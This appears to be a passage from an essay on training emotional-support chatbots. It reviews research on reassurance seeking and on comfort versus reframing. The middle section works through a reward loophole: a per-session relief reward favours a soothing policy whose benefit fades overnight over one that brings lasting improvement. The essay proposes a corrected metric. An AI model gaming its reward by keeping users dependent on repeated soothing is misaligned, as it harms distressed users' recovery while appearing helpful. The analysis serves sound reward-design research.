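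### Reassurance and repeated relief

Quick relief may help maintain some kinds of anxiety. *A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders* describes reassurance-seeking as a habit that relief strengthens. Someone asks whether a feared thing is true, the answer lowers their anxiety, and they become more likely to ask again. This becomes a problem when they still need reassurance after the answer, for instance because they doubt that it was sincere. Repeated requests can then strain the relationship and lead to worse answers.

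The pattern is particularly prominent in obsessive-compulsive disorder and health anxiety. *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* compares reassurance seeking to compulsive checking, but notes that asking someone else can also shift responsibility for a feared harm to that person. Sufferers and their families often regard reassurance as support, and the paper says research has lacked clear definitions to separate the two. A judge that reads only one transcript would probably also struggle to separate them, because a comforting sentence that helps at first can become part of a compulsion after many repetitions.

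Medical consultations also provide some weak evidence. *Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient* found that patients' anxiety fell immediately after a first consultation, but the fall was unrelated to the type or amount of reassurance. One week later, patients who had received reassurance in the form of a plan tended to have become more anxious. Spontaneous reassurance also predicted a later rise in anxiety, but not after the analysis adjusted for other factors. The study was observational, so patients who received more reassurance may already have been more likely to get worse. It also tested several associations, some of which may be due to chance.

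If relief fades between conversations, even a terminal reward can favour the wrong policy. Suppose a user starts session $s$ with distress $a_s$ and ends it with distress $b_s$, and each session's reward is the fall, $a_s - b_s$. Over $S$ sessions, the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{s=1}^{S}(a_s - b_s) = (a_1 - b_S) + \sum_{s=1}^{S-1}(a_{s+1} - b_s)$$

The first part is the user's overall improvement. The second is the distress that returned between sessions, and it counts in the policy's favour.

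Using the numbers from the invented dialogues, suppose soothing lowers distress from 80 to 64 each day, but distress returns to 80 overnight. The policy earns 48 points over three days. If exploration lowers distress from 80 to 40 once and the relief lasts, the policy earns only 40. Soothing earns more because the reward counts each daily fall without subtracting the overnight rises, the same loophole as in the simulated cyclist's reward.

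RLVER and RLFF-ESC do not create this incentive directly, because each training conversation is with a new user and a later relapse doesn't affect the policy's reward. The incentive would appear if a developer trained a policy on relief reported by people who kept coming back. Scoring each session by the user's distress at the start of the next one would remove it. In the example, measuring the change from the first day to the start of the fourth would give soothing a reward of 0 and exploration a reward of 40.

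### When comfort is what a person needs

Comfort can be worth offering despite the evidence that it does not help people recover. In Nils and Rimé's experiment, comfort made people feel less lonely and closer to the listener, although neither effect was detectable two days later. Someone who has just received bad news may need company for an evening more than a new perspective. A reward that gave no credit for comfort would train a policy to neglect this need.

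Comfort also did not prevent reframing from working. Participants who received both were less upset two days later than those who received comfort alone (6.09 compared with 7.15), and they gave the conversation the highest rating for benefit. They were slightly more upset than those who received reframing alone, but the two kinds of response did not interact significantly. The combination looks better than reframing with deliberate detachment if the supporter hopes to keep the person talking.

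The best order for comfort and reframing is less clear. Nils and Rimé argue that people are often unwilling to change their view of an event soon after it happens. At that point they mostly want understanding and validation, so it may be best to comfort them first and offer another perspective later. Yet in Nils and Rimé's experiment, reframing worked within minutes of the film, possibly because the participants had no personal stake in the events and so could more easily accept another view of them. A person whose partner has just left may feel dismissed when told "there is another way to see this."

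The experiment is also limited evidence about whether comfort should come before exploration, because the listeners and participants were already close. A listener who skipped comfort still had the participant's trust, which a chatbot usually lacks at the start. If trust determines whether a person will answer a painful question honestly, opening with comfort could make exploration possible, even if the comfort itself does nothing for later distress. A return or a look-ahead reward could credit comfort for this, but only if the simulated user withholds information from a supporter it doesn't trust.

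There is less evidence on the effects of challenging someone at the wrong time. Cheng and colleagues chose fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing their participants, and the listeners in Nils and Rimé's experiment offered encouraging facts. Neither experiment tested what happens when a chatbot disputes the account of someone in crisis. A person who feels judged may stop replying, leaving the chatbot no later turn in which to repair the mistake.

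A supporter who has heard only one side of a quarrel often can't tell whether to comfort or challenge the person. Someone who blames themselves unfairly needs to hear that they are not at fault, while someone who has hurt a friend may need to hear that they are, and their first messages can look similar. Asking what happened is useful in both cases. Researchers could test whether comfort makes people more willing to answer by randomising whether comfort or questions come first in conversations between strangers, and could measure distress again several days later.
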